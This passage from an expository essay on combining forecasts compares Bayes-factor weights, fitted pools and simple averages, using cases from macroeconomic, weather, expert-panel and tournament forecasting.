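Past performance was a poor guide in these data. In Clemen and Winkler's test, giving all the weight to the model that had done best on the previous forecast produced a mean squared error 12.2 per cent lower than the fitted weights did. Giving it all to the model that had done worst produced an error 10.6 per cent lower. Two other rules matched the simple average. One ignored the correlations between the models' errors, and the other was a Bayesian method that did not use Bayes factors between the models. Its prior on the size and correlation of the errors treated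 the four models as interchangeable, which pulled the weights towards equality.

Bayes-factor weights for these models need an assumed spread, as they did for the hog-price forecasts. If each forecast of real growth is treated as the center of a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 3.5 points at one quarter ahead and 4.9 points at four quarters ahead would be about the size of the typical errors. With those spreads, after the 25 or so quarters that Clemen and Winkler scored, the Data Resources model would have had a weight of about 0.03 at one quarter ahead, where it was the worst of the four models, and 0.72 at four quarters ahead, where it was the best.

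The Data Resources model had a lower mean squared error than the average in six of the eight comparisons, but nobody could have known that in 1971. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe many results that favour simple averages, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large public time-series forecasting contest, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. Genre and colleagues found that few methods beat the simple average for growth and unemployment forecasts. Wang and colleagues add that the result depends on which forecasts go into the average, and Clemen and Winkler had said the same about forecasters in the same "league". In the share-price data, equal weights on three of the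 models scored slightly better than the fitted pool, but Geweke and Amisano had picked those three after seeing the results. An equal average of all six would have given a sixth of the weight to a model whose score trailed the best model's by 1,253.

### Weights that change with conditions

Equal weights give no extra weight to a forecaster who is reliably better in some circumstances. In *Local prediction pools*, Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021) compute Bayes weights from only part of the record. The organizer chooses variables that might affect the forecasters' accuracy, such as the state of the business cycle, and finds past occasions when those variables had values similar to today's. The organizer then adds up each forecaster's log scores on those occasions and turns the totals into Bayes weights. The weights are equal if no past occasion is similar, because every total is then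 zero, and they are the ordinary Bayes weights if every past occasion is similar.

In a simulated example, an outcome is the sum of two variables plus noise, and each of two experts sees only one of the variables. The first expert does well when the second variable is near its average and badly when it is far from it. Local records can capture this pattern, which a single weight for each expert can't.

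Oelrich and colleagues found that local pools forecast macroeconomic variables and daily demand at a bicycle rental company better than fitted pools with a single set of weights. A second setting in their method controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in score. They added it because the plain Bayes rule sets that sharpness by the number of similar occasions, which may not give the best forecasts.

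### Weather forecasts and a misleading name

In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) combined five 48-hour forecasts of temperature in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The forecasts came from the same weather model, started from the analyses of different forecasting centres. The researchers corrected each forecast for bias by regression, put a normal distribution around it, and took a weighted average of the five distributions. They describe each weight as the posterior probability that its forecast is the best.

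But they did not compute the weights from marginal likelihoods. They chose the weights and the common spread by maximum likelihood, using forecasts and readings from the previous 25 days. With $g_k(y_i)$ for the density that forecast k gave to reading i, and $a_k$ for a prior weight, the two methods start from different expressions:

$$\text{Bayes weights: } \sum_k a_k \prod_i g_k(y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{fitted weights: } \prod_i \sum_k w_k\, g_k(y_i) .$$

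The expression on the left rests on the usual Bayesian assumption that one forecast is right for the entire record. In the expression on the right, a different forecast may be best for each reading, and the weights are how often each one is best. Maximizing the right-hand expression gives a fitted pool, much like stacking, so this method's success is not evidence for Bayes-factor weights.

Fitted weights can differ greatly from Bayes factors. In the training data for one June forecast, the two most accurate members had typical errors of 3.11 and 3.17 degrees and fitted weights of 0.38 and 0.27. If the window had contained 1,000 readings with independent errors, and each member had a spread of 3.1 degrees, the Bayes factor between them would have been about 300 million to one. The third most accurate member got a weight of only 0.03, while two less accurate members got more. Its forecasts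 had a correlation of 0.98 with the second member's, so it added little. Bayes factors don't account for this overlap.

The combined forecast had a typical error of 2.94 degrees, compared with 3.18 for the plain average of the five members and 3.15 for the best of them. Part of this improvement came from the bias correction. The best single member had an error of 3.01 after correction. Raftery and colleagues did not report results for an equal average of the corrected forecasts, which would have been the fairest comparison.

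The method's clearest success was in describing uncertainty. If the five forecasts had been a fair sample of what might happen, the actual temperature would have fallen between the lowest and highest of them two thirds of the time, but it did so 29 per cent of the time. The fitted mixture's 90 per cent intervals contained the temperature 90 per cent of the time and were about a third as wide as intervals based only on the range of past temperatures.

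*Bayesian model averaging* still has this second meaning in weather forecasting. *Calibrated surface temperature forecasts from the Canadian ensemble prediction system* describes the same kind of method for 16 forecasts over a year, with training periods of 25 to 80 days.

### Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Panels of human experts rarely have a long track record, so Roger Cooke's classical model tests each expert on about ten questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). For each question, the expert gives the values that they think the true value has a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into six intervals, which should contain 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5 per cent of the true values.

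The analyst counts the share $s_j$ of true values that landed in each interval and compares it with the expected share $p_j$:

$$2N \sum_j s_j \ln \frac{s_j}{p_j} .$$

When the number of questions N is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom for an accurate expert. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a value at least as large. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, then rescales the products across experts to get weights that sum to one.

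Suppose ten true values fall 0, 2, 3, 3, 2, 0 across Nora's six intervals and 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 across Otto's. Nora's accuracy score is 0.82 and Otto's is 0.01. Even if Otto scores twice as high for narrowness, Nora gets 98 per cent of the weight. Cooke designed the rule so that experts can't make up for overconfidence by giving narrow intervals.

Cooke rejects adding up log scores question by question, because an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses gets the same total for 100 heads as for 50. That is correct, but Bayes weights would still respond if anyone else on the panel had given heads a higher probability. After 100 heads, an expert who had said 0.6 each time would be favoured over the first by 80 million to one. Log scores fail to reveal the first expert's error only when the whole panel shares it, and Cooke's test can detect it in that case.

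Cooke's score also has a weakness as a weight. For perfectly accurate experts, it is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts' errors are independent, one will score at least twice as high as the other half the time by chance. Cooke says ten questions can identify only large differences between experts, but argues that differences on expert panels usually are large. Since the analyst already turns each expert's five values into a full density, the analyst could also compute Bayes weights from the same panels for comparison.

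Tournaments have the opposite problem, with many forecasters but few forecasts from each. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, studied 2,365 people who forecast 166 international political events between 2011 and 2013. Participants typically answered only a small share of the questions, and most made just one or two forecasts on a question. Satopää and colleagues judged that they could not reliably estimate each person's bias, so they sorted people into five groups by self-rated expertise. For each group, they estimated one number that measures how far its log odds are too extreme or not extreme enough. Their model combines the adjusted forecasts and tracks how the crowd's opinion changes from day to day.

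Bayes weights on individuals would have rewarded luck in such a crowd. If everyone had answered all 166 questions with equal skill, and chance made their log scores on each question vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the luckiest of the 2,365 would typically have finished 13 or 14 points ahead of the average person. That lead corresponds to odds of several hundred thousand to one. An organizer who mistook those odds for evidence of skill would rely on a handful of lucky people in the next tournament.

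### One history at a time

In both the simulations and the records, Bayes weights soon concentrate on one candidate and then do no better than that candidate. Vassend's simulated stacking weights did badly in the smallest samples, and so did the weights that Clemen and Winkler fitted to 20 forecasts.

Stacking did best in the open-set simulations of Yao and colleagues, but in the macroeconomic record equal weights beat the fitted pool by 6.7. One likely reason is that a simulated process usually stays the same throughout, while the American economy changed. With hindsight, the best fixed weights (in the order of the table) were 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13 for 1966 to 1984, and 0.11, 0 and 0.89 for 1985 to 2007. For the whole record they were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and they would have beaten equal weights by only 0.14. The gain was this small because the record combines periods that favoured different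 models. A researcher who had only the years from 1985 to 2007 would have concluded that fitted weights were better.

The simulations by Riha and colleagues favoured the larger of two models in many cases, but in Amisano and Geweke's comparison the largest model, the vector autoregression, had the worst total. The larger model in the simulations contained the truth or came close to it, while Amisano and Geweke's tests found that none of their three economic models did.

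The number of forecasts overstates the evidence in these records. The 184 quarters include only a few severe recessions and one financial crisis, and much of the difference between the models arose in a dozen quarters. Amisano and Geweke also used the data as revised by February 2012, which no forecaster had at the time, though they doubt that this changed the main result. In the weather study, the thousands of temperature readings came from six months in one region, where neighbouring stations share fronts and storms. Raftery and colleagues treat the forecast errors as independent, though they say the errors probably are not. They also chose the 25-day window by comparing results on the same days they used to evaluate the method.
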